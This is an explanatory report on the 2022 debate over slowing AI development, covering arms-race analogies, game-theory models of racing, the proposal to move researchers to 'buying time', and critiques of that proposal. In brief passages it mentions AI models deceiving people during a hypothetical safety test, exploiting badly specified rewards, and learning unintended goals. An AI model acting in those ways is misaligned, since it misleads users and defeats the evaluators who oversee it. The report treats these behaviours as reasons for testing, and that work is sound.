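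The second case was the "missile gap". In November 1957 the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and CIA estimated that the Soviets would have several hundred, perhaps as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the military, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. Belfield guessed that the overestimate had brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

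He worried that people who feared AI would one day make the same mistake. They might believe in an "AGI gap", in which a dangerous rival had a better than 10% chance of building AGI first, and call for a national sprint. A sprint that took the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one.

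Before supporting anything like that, he wanted people to be highly confident that the rival was sprinting. He suggested watching whether leading researchers stopped publishing, where large amounts of computing power went, and what governments spent. He also wanted people to be suspicious of secrecy. The estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above Top Secret, so few people learned that the alarm had been false. He reminded scientists that neither programme could have gone ahead without their advocacy and labour, so they did not have to treat a sprint as something politicians would do anyway.

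One reader saw hindsight bias in this, arguing that in 1939 nobody knew what Germany would do, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one could justify the project. Belfield agreed, and had already written that the scientists were arguably right to start. He was more troubled that finding out the truth changed so little. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign over it. The United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

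Another reader pointed out that Belfield had based his lessons on two cases that fitted them. The essay itself mentions a counterexample. The Americans estimated that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, but they took four years. Belfield accepted that he had not shown a general pattern and said he had meant to write a cautionary tale. His cases don't establish how likely China is to be racing, but they do show that very able people with access to secret intelligence have been badly wrong about whether a rival was racing them, and that the mistake led them to give up years they could have taken without losing anything.

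AI companies benefit from the belief that America is racing China and have spent years promoting it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". The companies' financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it does make them unreliable judges of whether America needs to move faster.

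### Grace's three games

Grace had a more basic doubt about whether either side had a reason to race, even if both could. She was already working on an answer to Alexander when Michaël Trazzi interviewed her for his podcast, The Inside View. An index of her podcast appearances kept by peterhartree dates the episode to 16 September 2022, nearly eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release. She told Trazzi that the winner of an ordinary arms race is not destroyed. When winning may kill the winner too, she said, a country should sometimes race, depending on the details, but often should not.

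Her December essay turned this into three games. In each, two players own ten units of property apiece and decide whether to build, which costs one unit. In the first game, the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the second, which she called the suicide race, if either player builds, both lose all their property. In the third, the "safety-or-suicide race", building destroys everything with some probability p, and otherwise the arms race rules apply.

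In the third game, a player who builds alone spends 1, then gains 10 with probability 1 − p or loses 10 with probability p, so the expected payoff is −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p. The other player loses 10 either way, to the builder or to the disaster. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each spends 1 and has a further expected loss of 10p from the disaster. The first two games are the cases p = 0 and p = 1.

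| | Arms race (p = 0) | Even odds (p = 0.5) | Suicide race (p = 1) | Any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds, each gets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One builds, the builder gets | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20p |
| One builds, the other gets | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build, each gets | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10p |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players build and get −1, though both would get 0 if neither built. In the suicide race, building is never worthwhile, so a rival gives neither player a reason to hurry. At even odds, each player does best to copy the other. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and abstaining gives −10. If the rival abstains, building gives −1 and abstaining gives 0.

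Grace supplied the parameters and the even-odds case, and this report derives the general thresholds from her numbers. If the rival abstains, building is better only if 9 − 20p > 0, or p < 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better only if −1 − 10p > −10, or p < 0.9. A player should therefore always build when p is below 0.45, never build when it is above 0.9, and match the rival in between.

Matching the other player's choice is hard because neither knows in advance what the other will do. If a player thinks the rival will build with probability q, then at even odds (p = 0.5) building has an expected payoff of −1 − 5q and abstaining has −10q. The player should therefore build if q is above 20%, and abstain only if at least 80% sure that the rival will abstain. For any p in the middle range, the cut-off for q is 2 − 0.9/p, which rises to 50% when p is 0.6 and to 80% when p is 0.75. So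 the more dangerous both players think the technology is, the less confident each needs to be that the other will abstain.

Belfield's warning also applies most strongly in the middle range, where a false report that the rival has started can lead both players to build when both would otherwise have held back. Below 0.45, a player builds whether or not the rival is racing.

Grace said that the numbers were made up, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. She told Trazzi that she put the chance of AI destroying the world at roughly 7%. With p at 7%, the game is an ordinary arms race, in which both sides should build. But the result changes if extinction is much worse than losing to a rival. If extinction has a payoff of −D for each player and losing to the rival still has a payoff of −10, the lone builder's payoff becomes 9 − (10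 + D)p. With D at 100, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once p is above about 8%. For the same to be true at 7%, extinction has to be about twelve times as bad as losing to the rival.

The upper threshold stays at 0.9 however large D is. If the rival is certain to build, a player who holds back faces the same chance of extinction as one who builds, and also loses the property. Making extinction worse therefore strengthens the case for both players holding back, but not for one holding back alone.

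Much depends on how someone ranks a rival's victory against extinction, and Grace's friends tended to press her on this. They argued that if there was any hope of surviving, and the other side was going to build anyway, the whole future depended on whose values won. Grace asked whether foreign values were really so much worse. She thought any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of making something wonderful. Her friends replied that the other side might be more foolish and might permanently "lock in" some badly thought-out version of what it wanted. Grace said she would need to work through that question on paper.

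### When safety work helps the rival

She made a spreadsheet to model the race. In her fuller model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and its chance of building AGI first rises with its capabilities effort relative to the other's. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus some fraction of its rival's, on the assumption that useful results spread. The value of the outcome depends on who wins and whether the winner's system is aligned. In a second version, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is fixed independently of their choices.

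In the three small games, a player who holds back gains nothing by it if the other builds. The spreadsheet's most important change is that this player's safety work may still make the winner's system safer.

Grace gave an example that she thought would sound to most people like a reason to race. A player chooses how much effort to put into safety, while its rival puts everything into capabilities. An unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. With an aligned AGI, the player always gets the best outcome, but the rival has a 5% chance of ending up somewhere mediocre and slightly bad. Going from no safety work to full safety work cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. On these assumptions, the player should still put everything into safety and lose the race.

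A rough reconstruction shows why. It assumes that utopia is worth 1 and extinction 0, that the remaining 86% of unaligned cases count as utopia, and that half of full safety gives an even chance of alignment. If both players work only on capabilities, the expected value is about 0.86 whoever wins. If one works only on safety, the rival is sure to win but is much more likely to have an aligned system, and the expected value is about 0.91.

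The result depends on the rival's victory being nearly as good as one's own. In this example, it is only about five percentage points worse if the rival's system is aligned, so there is little to gain by beating the rival. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to be almost worthless, even with an aligned system, would get the opposite answer from the same spreadsheet. The result also depends on the rival using the safety research it receives. Grace's friends doubted that it would, but in this example even a little use of the research is enough to make going slower better than all-out speed.

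Grace thought the models were flawed in many ways but better than the intuitions behind racing. She claimed only that whether to go faster or slower depends on many plausible assumptions. That is far from showing that anyone should slow down, but her models don't support treating the answer as obvious, as people who raise the race objection do.

Separately, she argued that if the lab that cares most about safety wins the race but still doesn't know how to make its system safe, everyone dies anyway. Racing to be first makes sense only for a lab that expects to be able to solve that problem, and racing leaves less time to solve it.

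### Carlsmith's stag hunt

In 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, took up Grace's argument with different numbers. In his example, two countries can build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other does. If humanity survives, the country that built it first shapes the world order. When the other country is rushing, there is a strong argument for rushing too, because winning means both a lower risk of extinction and a better world for the survivors.

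But if the eventual risk is 10% when neither side rushes, with a world order somewhere between the two, then rushing while the rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Carlsmith thought the better world order could easily not be worth that. How much better it would have to be can be calculated from his figures by scoring extinction as 0 and a world led by your own country as 1. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order, so restraint is better if the shared order is worth more than about 0.56. If that order is exactly halfway between the two countries' preferred worlds, restraint is better as long as a world led by the rival is worth more than about 0.11, so even someone who thinks very badly of the rival could prefer mutual restraint.

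Carlsmith compared this to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can bring down a stag, while a hunter alone can only catch a hare, so each wants to hunt the stag if the others will and the hare if they won't. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs can depend on what the players expect. A country that announces that its opponent will obviously race gives that opponent a reason to race.

In other versions, going slowly is the only sensible choice. If one country's alignment effort can fail while the other's succeeds, a second country joining the rush adds to the danger. Grace's third game leaves this out, since p is the same whether one player builds or both do. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − (1 − p)², and in her game building is no longer the best response to another builder once p reaches about 0.68, instead of 0.9.

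His most serious caveat was about players who don't believe in the risk. Such a player will rush whatever the others do, and won't want an agreement for everyone to slow down, because it sees nothing to gain. The game is then worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because even in a prisoner's dilemma both players want a treaty, though each is tempted to break it.

With Grace's numbers, one player who doubts the danger can lead both to build. If one player puts p at 0.05 and the other at 0.6, the first builds whatever the other does. The second would hold back if its rival did, but its best reply to a rival that is certain to build is to build too. If the second player is right about the risk, each then expects to lose 7, when both could have had 0. Grace's answer was that if AI is that dangerous, accurate information should persuade people, since no country wants to destroy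 itself. That works only if the evidence persuades them before they build.

Carlsmith noted that even without an agreement, a single developer with a comfortable lead can "burn" it, spending the extra time on safety without falling behind. But the size of the lead limits that time, and if everyone hurries in order to have a lead to burn, there may not be much of one. He was fairly pessimistic about using domestic regulation to restrain companies in the same country, and more so about restraint between countries, which he thought might give ground to authoritarian governments.

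### Alexander's later essays on races

Alexander became more sceptical of the word "race". In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* he noted that no part of American car policy is about winning the car race with China. He suspected that some people had picked up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, without questioning the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that AI could destroy humanity unless somebody aligns it in time, so companies that care about alignment might want to reach the dangerous point before companies that don't. He called this academic for now. That weakens the race objection for labs, since a careful lab gains little by arriving first with no method for making its system safe.

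He did not turn against AI, though. In October 2023 he estimated around a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50% chance that the next hundred years would end in death or steep decline without AI. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds a lot without adding much to the second danger.

He discussed China most fully in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried on 2 December 2025. For the sake of argument, he accepted that there was a race. The United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. As he understood it, China planned to stay a year or two behind in model quality and win by putting AI to use faster in areas such as factories and drones.

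He compared that with the cost of the safety laws then under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly required the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their systems could help with mass-casualty attacks. He guessed that the testing would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a very large model. People in the labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of laws. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

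Chip exports mattered far more. Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington approved the advanced chip sales it was then considering. He was exasperated that some people who opposed safety laws in the name of beating China also supported selling it the chips.

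He thought safety laws might even help America. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A small law now could also prevent a catastrophe that would lead to much harsher laws.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* praises the essay as well argued but disagrees with it. The reply identifies the estimate that safety rules add at most 1–2% to training costs as one of the main supports for Alexander's case. Alexander had considered the possibility that his estimate was off by a factor of ten and that there were ten such rules, and he admitted that this could tip a close race. Ten successive 10% increases would multiply costs by about 2.6 and cut a tenfold advantage to a little under fourfold, which is still a smaller loss than he expected from open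 chip sales.

The essay addresses a milder proposal than the one Alexander had discussed in 2022. A law that adds 2% to the cost of a model hardly slows AI, and would not count as slowing it under Brundage's definition. A country that stopped on its own for two years would use up the whole lead that Alexander described, and he did not defend doing that. He wrote that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and cited the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign. He also acknowledged that the race objection could become a good one later, if much stronger regulations arrived at about the time China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

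Alexander's description of China in 2025 complicates Carlsmith's caveat. Alexander wrote that, with some exceptions, the Chinese did not really believe in superintelligence, and that if they did they would not be so relaxed about being a year or two behind. A government like that would not sign a treaty out of fear of superintelligence, but it would also have no reason to race to build it. In 2022 Alexander had asked readers to worry about China getting superintelligence in 2048, but by his later account China was mostly trying to do something else, at least for the moment.

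## November 2022: the proposal to move people from alignment research to buying time

On 5 November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, about how the AI safety community should use its few hundred researchers. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the hardest parts of alignment. They now thought many of these people would do more good by delaying AGI, so that others had longer to solve alignment.

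They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and wanted to reduce this to 50%, with the other half buying time. They also thought about 90% of competent community builders were trying to produce more alignment researchers, and wanted to reduce this to 70%. Their summary gave ranges for the share of people who should be buying time: 40–60% of researchers and 20–40% of community builders.

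They gave this advice assuming that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. They most wanted to move people who had tried alignment research, sometimes for years, without finding promising ideas, and did not want people who had such ideas to stop.

### What buying time involved

A week later, the same three published a list of projects in *Ways to buy time*. They thought the arrival date of AGI depended largely on how worried people at the labs were, whether those people had something concrete to do about it, and how much they would have to give up to do it. Most of the projects were therefore aimed at lab staff and other machine learning researchers, and hardly any involved voters or legislators.

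They put most weight on talking to AGI researchers directly, demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, and holding events where lab staff and alignment researchers could meet. Their other proposals included clearer written arguments, attacks on the alignment methods that labs were relying on, support for the labs' safety teams, and common safety standards. They thought one or two good teams could organise all the events the field needed, but at least five could work on demonstrations.

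Their example of a demonstration was a project led by Beth Barnes to develop tests for dangerous models. They imagined a lab, Magma, that is about to release a model and asks Barnes's team to test it first. The team finds that the model deceives people in certain situations. Magma delays the release and works with the testers on a fix, and if the evidence is striking enough, other labs slow down too.

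Larsen and colleagues also wanted labs to publish less. Google had reported that running some layers of its PaLM language model in parallel sped it up by 15%, and they thought Google would have gone without this gain if nobody had published the technique. They hoped other labs would copy Anthropic's commitment not to publish capabilities beyond the state of the art, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI and help it instead.

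Several readers thought the label was wrong. One asked why the three did not call it persuading AI researchers. Another, TW123, objected to treating delay as the main benefit and everything else as a bonus, arguing that if labs became more worried, they might spend far more on safety themselves and actually use the methods that alignment researchers invented. TW123 also doubted that the problem would be solved at any particular moment, since more work could always make a system more reliable.

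The breadth of the category also casts doubt on the 80% figure. One commenter thought close to half of the alignment community was already buying time by this definition, because safety staff at labs can persuade their employers not to release a dangerous model, and much empirical work demonstrates failures. If so, the field had already reached the proposed split.

### How much delay one person must cause

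The main argument for switching was that a delay gives everyone working on alignment more time. One reader, Emrik, wrote that no other sentence had ever changed their mind so much or so fast, and expressed the argument as a calculation.

Suppose n equally productive researchers each do w units of research a year, and AGI is T years away. A researcher who stays in alignment contributes wT. If the same person instead delays AGI by d years, the others do about nwd more research, so switching pays if

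d > T / n.

If 300 alignment researchers have ten years left before AGI, the average researcher's work over that decade equals what the whole field does in a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. Someone who spent the decade working to delay AGI, and delayed it by two weeks, would therefore contribute more.

Linch replied to Akash's post of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers, a figure Linch had heard, and guessed that 30,000 people were advancing capabilities. On the face of it, that made buying time 100 times less efficient on average, so a person would need to be 100 times better at it than at alignment research.

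The two arguments can be put in the same units. If AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, taking one of 30,000 people out of the field for ten years delays AGI by 10/30,000 of a year, or about three hours. That is a hundredth of the 12 days needed. This ratio is 30,000 divided by 300, so it doesn't depend on how much time is left. Both headcounts were rough guesses made in 2022. Another commenter, Max Clarke, thought only about 30 people were advancing the frontier in alignment and perhaps 3,000 in capabilities, which gives the same ratio.

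Emrik answered that the size of the opposition doesn't affect the choice between alignment research and buying time, because it makes both less likely to succeed. Linch disagreed, arguing that labs would gladly adopt alignment if it were as easy as installing a free software package, but that people whose careers depend on building AGI have a reason to resist a request to stop. The more such people there are, Linch argued, the harder it is to persuade them. Emrik conceded that these points were fair, but added that in a larger field, a good argument can reach more people and a rule that covers all of them is more valuable.

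Linch's figure is a good guide to a campaign that persuades researchers one at a time, as lc had tried to do at EleutherAI. To break even, each campaigner would have to keep 100 average capabilities researchers out of the field for a decade, without their employers replacing them. The number is lower if the campaigner persuades unusually important researchers.

Emrik's side is right if a few people can influence a decision that delays the whole field. A ten-person team that spends a year on a safety test gives up ten of the 300 researcher-years that the field produces annually, so it needs to delay AGI by about 12 days to make up for the lost research. If the test leads the top lab to hold back a dangerous model for a month, and no other lab overtakes it, the team has done well over what it needed to. In 2022 nobody had shown that a lab would respond to a test in this way.

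Persuading a capabilities researcher to move into alignment is much easier to justify. If the recruit is as productive as the persuader, one success in ten years makes up for all the research the persuader gave up, even without counting the three-hour delay. But this is an argument for recruitment, which most community builders were already doing. One commenter thought that doubling the small alignment field would be relatively easy, while buying time meant getting many people to stop doing something they had incentives to do.

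Larsen and colleagues' own rough estimate was that an hour spent buying time would be worth 1.5 to 5 hours of research. For that to hold with 300 researchers and ten years until AGI, each person who switched would have to delay AGI by about 18 to 61 days, or offset 150 to 500 average capabilities researchers. They had not published their calculations and were still revising them.

### Which researchers should switch

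The calculation changes if some researchers are much better than others. Larsen and colleagues thought the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose that ten of the 300 each do 50 times as much as each of the other 290.

| Who switches for ten years | Delay needed to break even | Average capabilities researchers to offset |
|---|---|---|
| One of 300 equal researchers | 12 days | 100 |
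| One of the 290 ordinary researchers | 5 days | 38 |
| One of the ten best researchers | 8 months | 2,000 |

This supports their advice that people with a reasonable chance of being among the best should stay in research. They suggested that 6 to 12 months of trying was often enough to tell who had such a chance, but they also said that feedback in alignment research was poor and that the very best were extremely hard to pick out from the top 10% of junior researchers. Emrik thought talent for buying time might be even more unevenly distributed, because it depends on social influence, and a few people have most of it. Another commenter noticed that the skills they listed for buying time, such as designing experiments and building on other people's ideas, were largely those of a good empirical researcher, and that alignment needed such people too.

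The 12-day figure also applies to only one person. In a field of 300, reducing the share who work directly on alignment from 80% to 50% would cut their number from 240 to 150. If all of them are equally productive, the remaining 150 would need 16 years to do what 240 could have done in ten, so the shift breaks even only if it delays AGI by six years. If the ten best researchers stay in alignment research, the delay needed is about 17 months.

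Even 17 months is longer than the lead the three thought the careful labs had. Their best guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. A reallocation on this scale would therefore have to slow the competitors as well. The three recognised the danger that the careful labs could lose their lead, and Larsen considered it the best argument against buying time. But they thought most of the risk came from nobody having a solution to alignment, so they were willing to accept a somewhat lower chance that the winning lab would use a solution in return for a higher chance that one existed.

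They also thought a year gained just before AGI, when researchers might have powerful AI assistants, could be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year of research in 2022. Emrik countered that a good alignment idea found early makes everyone's later work more efficient, so early research may be worth more than the formula suggests.

The multiplier also applies to mistakes. By the same figures, accidentally bringing AGI forward by 12 days would cancel ten years of an average researcher's work. Clarke worried that a clumsy attempt to buy time would fail and also put machine learning researchers off cooperating later. He thought that failing at alignment research did no more harm than spending the time building websites. RobertM, another commenter, doubted that alignment research was so safe. He said quite a lot of capabilities advances had come from work meant to help alignment, and gave OpenAI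 as an example.

### Reinventing AI governance

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thought Larsen and colleagues had reinvented AI governance and AI strategy under another name, apparently without finding out what people in those fields already knew. He was unimpressed by anyone who had worked on AI safety for a long time and realised only in late 2022 that governance might matter. Buying time requires difficult coordination between organisations, and he thought it a bad sign that Larsen and colleagues had not coordinated with the people already working on it. He added that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the more ambitious work. He wanted people who understood both alignment and strategy, and feared an influx of people who understood neither.

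The three had acknowledged that they knew the governance community less well and that some of their ideas might already be widespread there. But their limited knowledge affected what they proposed. A commenter called Mau noted that competition law might prevent labs from agreeing to slow down together, since regulators can treat an agreement between rivals as a cartel. Changing the law could help, and so could creating an official standards body, because companies have more freedom to coordinate on standards. The body could set standards even before anyone knew how to make AI safe, for instance by specifying what kinds of training runs to avoid or when to stop one.

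Mau also thought technical people dismissed government too quickly because they knew it mainly from the news. The United States had a discretionary budget of about $1.5 trillion, a close relationship with nearly every developed country, and most of the leading labs on its territory. Mau recommended at least ten hours of reading and ten of conversation before trying to contribute. Another participant agreed that the reading was worthwhile but didn't want it to be required before people could suggest plans.

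This affects the multiplier because persuading researchers individually gives the worst return in Linch's comparison, while a law or binding standard can affect thousands of people at once. The three concentrated on labs, so they said little about some of the methods most likely to produce the delay their argument required.

### The effect of campaigning on honest reasoning

Byrnes had worried in April that campaigners would antagonise AI researchers. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, worried more about what campaigning would do to the campaigners. In his comments on the post by Larsen and colleagues, he argued that a community organised around political action would be much harder to keep sane than one organised around shared standards of reasoning. He thought many of the proposed projects would tempt people to exaggerate or lie to gain power, high-integrity people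 would leave, and the concepts of AI alignment would become muddled both in the community and in public. He particularly advised young people not to spend their first few years in the field trying to convince others.

Someone asked why the community could not sacrifice a little integrity to win power, then recover its integrity once the world was safe. Habryka answered that people who reason slightly worse also care slightly less about reasoning well, so each compromise makes the next one easier. He also expected AI to make the world at least as chaotic as COVID had. The community had noticed the pandemic early, he said, but then kept itself locked down for far too long, so its judgement could not safely get any worse. He argued that the community's billions of dollars and its ability to direct thousands of talented young people would attract others who wanted to use them. He also thought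 that people who caught each other reasoning badly would stop trusting each other, and that alignment would still require very clear thinking.

Habryka thought some of the damage had already happened. People had forced alignment arguments into the format of machine learning papers to reach researchers in that field. He wrote that the papers were terrible and left some readers believing that OpenAI had aligned its language models or that a little more training on human feedback would solve the problem.

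Larsen and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that some claims, such as that a system can exploit a badly specified reward or learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended, were well supported, and that most machine learning researchers had not seriously engaged with them. They also said that talking to outsiders was a good way to find out where the AI safety community was wrong. In *Ways to buy time* they agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and asked readers to understand them before starting. Another participant thought the criticism applied mainly to outreach, since building a test for deceptive behaviour involves little persuasion. That is a good defence of the testing projects, but Larsen and colleagues had put direct outreach among their top priorities.

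Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had tested whether people could do the outreach well. He had recently asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave an argument that he did not consider clearly flawed. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, mostly did what its users wanted when it was able to, and people often could not explain why a larger version would not do the same. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test.

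Increasing the share of people buying time from 20% to 50% of a field of 300 would add 90 people, more than Shah thought could make the argument properly. He was applying his own standard to a small sample, but even several times as many competent people would leave few for each of the seven kinds of project. He thought a small number of people could do some of this work well, often by joining a lab's safety or governance team, but that it would become harmful if hundreds tried. For example, he expected the demonstration that spread furthest to be inaccurate and to dominate the discussion.

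Shah said his best case for wide outreach was that a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" might happen to slow AI down. He wasn't confident this would help even if it worked. People might conclude that AI was unreliable, agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons, and then ignore warnings about general-purpose models because nobody was using those for anything so dangerous.

Shah's critics thought his test was too demanding or that people could learn to pass it. One said they could probably learn to convince him in one to three months, though Shah didn't expect most people doing outreach to try. Another argued that the public case can be made without a detailed theory of how AI goes wrong: labs are trying to build something smarter than humans, experts disagree about whether this is safe, and an unnecessary delay would be a much smaller mistake than extinction. Ordinary people can understand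 this argument and campaigners can make it honestly. It avoids much of Shah's objection, but it gives a lab no specific reason to hold back one model and release another.

### Alliances with other opponents of AI

Campaigners could also gain strength by joining people who opposed AI for other reasons. In December 2022, digital artists protested against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a site where they display their work, and some began raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules. On 26 December, Matthew Barnett (2022) argued in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* that people worried about extinction should be wary of supporting such campaigns just to slow AI down.

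Barnett sympathized with many of the arguments in Grace's essay, published four days earlier, and didn't mind people saying they agreed with delaying AI but for another reason. He objected to adopting the artists' policies just because they seemed better than nothing. He also thought an alliance with the artists might be mildly dishonest, though he based most of his case on its consequences.

AI development depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and restricting one leaves the others free to advance. Barnett thought that the choice of what to restrict affects the kind of AI people eventually build, and that some kinds are easier to align. If Congress allowed companies to train models only on works in the public domain, the result might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, because the works whose copyright has expired are that old. Alignment researchers might also lose access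 to data they needed. Quintin Pope, commenting on Barnett's post, thought this was a serious risk because language models acquired human values mainly by imitating human writing. Excluding most living writers would give the models less to learn from and deny those people any influence over the first transformative AI.

Barnett also thought that a bad law could be hard to replace. He argued that an agency set up to protect artists' jobs would hire people who cared about employment, and that removing them later would be harder than hiring people worried about extinction from the start. He expected better opportunities as AI advanced and more people noticed the danger. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, though, he thought helping vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". Five years was the near end of the range that Larsen, Wasil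 and Jimenez had forecast.

Many replies questioned whether anyone had proposed such an alliance. The LessWrong user scasper distinguished between working with a group on a specific goal and adopting its whole programme, and knew of nobody who had advocated the latter. scasper argued that rules that made image generators less profitable could also reduce revenue for companies that were speeding up riskier AI. For scasper, the key question was whether a rule hindered alignment research more than it hindered dangerous research, and Barnett had given no concrete account of how the copyright rules would do that. Another commenter said that the artists mostly wanted payment and the right to decide whether companies could train on their work, and wanted the same treatment musicians already received.

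David Manheim complained that Barnett was encouraging people to condemn collaboration without saying when it was wrong. Barnett replied, as an example, that he would not fund the artists' lobbying group, and Manheim agreed that funding it would be ineffective. Barnett accepted that he had been a bit vague and restored "Slightly" to his title to reflect his mixed feelings.

Jsevillamol thought that one of the artists' likely demands, labelling AI-generated content, seemed slightly good for safety. Another, removing copyright protection from AI images, would make them less profitable, but the effect on safety was unclear. Requiring consent for training data would make training more difficult, but it could also create a market in which companies invested in better datasets. Jsevillamol doubted that stricter copyright would hurt alignment much, because the most useful data for alignment, such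 as people's ratings of a model's answers, was probably not public.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy was uncertain about the overall effect of restrictions, which she thought depended on how strict the limits were. She believed that existing methods lacked some ingredients of AGI but might produce them by accident given enough computing power and data, and that the resulting system would probably be unaligned. Limits low enough to prevent this would help if they still allowed researchers to build an aligned system by better methods. Limits so low that nobody could build AGI would buy time. But if governments then relaxed them gradually, a developer with better methods might for a time have enough resources to build an unaligned system but not an aligned one.

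Other replies dealt with political strategy. Minh Nguyen, who had organised climate protests, thought people should ask the artists before assuming they would reject better policies. Even if half refused, safety researchers could work with the other half. Nguyen expected opposition to AI to grow regardless, and thought that if safety researchers stayed away, the angry groups would seek bad laws without their advice. In Nguyen's experience, because climate scientists and activists had worked separately, policymakers ignored the scientists and the activists adopted poorly informed demands. John Maxwell argued that a coalition that had passed one law could more easily pass another. He suggested making AI companies pay artists whose work they used, which would reduce the profit from AI without banning it. Barnett answered that passing one law helps with passing similar laws later but does not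 necessarily make it easier to switch to a completely different kind of regulation.

Remmelt Ellen rejected the more basic assumption that AGI can be made safe in the long run. If it can't, Ellen argued, there is no reason to worry, as Barnett did, about losing data useful for alignment research, and people should work with anyone who is trying to stop the companies.

In January 2024, a commenter returned to *Ways to buy time* to give Shah some credit for his prediction about false beliefs. As far as this commenter could tell, educated left-leaning people online had come to think that AI art was bad, that capitalism was the real danger, and that talk of extinction was hype from technology companies seeking favourable regulation. If that impression was accurate, people worried about extinction could still support some of the same rules as the artists and their sympathisers, but many of these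 allies would distrust them for talking about extinction.

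## December 2022: Katja Grace's case that restraint is ordinary and practicable

Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, after many months of discussing the idea with people who feared AI and collecting their reasons for rejecting it. She disputes most of those reasons in the essay. She tentatively guessed that some ways of slowing AI in the near term would do good, but said she could go either way.

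Grace felt more strongly about how people should approach the question. If a machine might kill everyone, not building it is an obvious thing to consider, so she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably". She thought people should spend a good while thinking before dismissing such a large range of options.

Grace's strongest view was that people were applying a double standard by treating difficulty as a reason to put more effort into alignment research but as a reason to drop any plan to get many people to hold back. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to technical work, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. She didn't think it was obvious whether alignment research or getting people to hold back was harder.

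She also suspected that people treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they dismiss a delay if it can't last forever and call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous project. She thought real effects usually depended on finite quantities. That is a good reply to outright dismissal, but it doesn't show that slowing AI would work, since two very hard tasks can both fail.

Her starting guess is easier to dispute. She thought slowing a dangerous technology was robustly good, while racing a rival superpower was good only if a particular theory was right, and terrible otherwise. One reader replied that many people around the American government would say the reverse, because they see staying ahead of China in every technology as plainly sensible and extinction from AI as the particular theory. Someone with that view would need evidence about AI before giving any weight to Grace's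 "probably".

### Technologies that people held back

Grace thought many people saw technology as a fixed path, so that avoiding any part of it would be both extreme and futile. She answered that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could. Many have no value, such as machines for spreading caviar on roads, so nobody builds them. She put AI systems that would probably destroy the world when used in the same class. People might build one by mistake, but no deep economic force would drive them to do it.

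Technologies that would be profitable are a harder test of whether people show restraint. Grace listed about ten that she guessed were valuable and that people seemed to have slowed drastically over safety or ethics. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. Such rules had also slowed her own work on a survey, where ethics review and European data law accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort.

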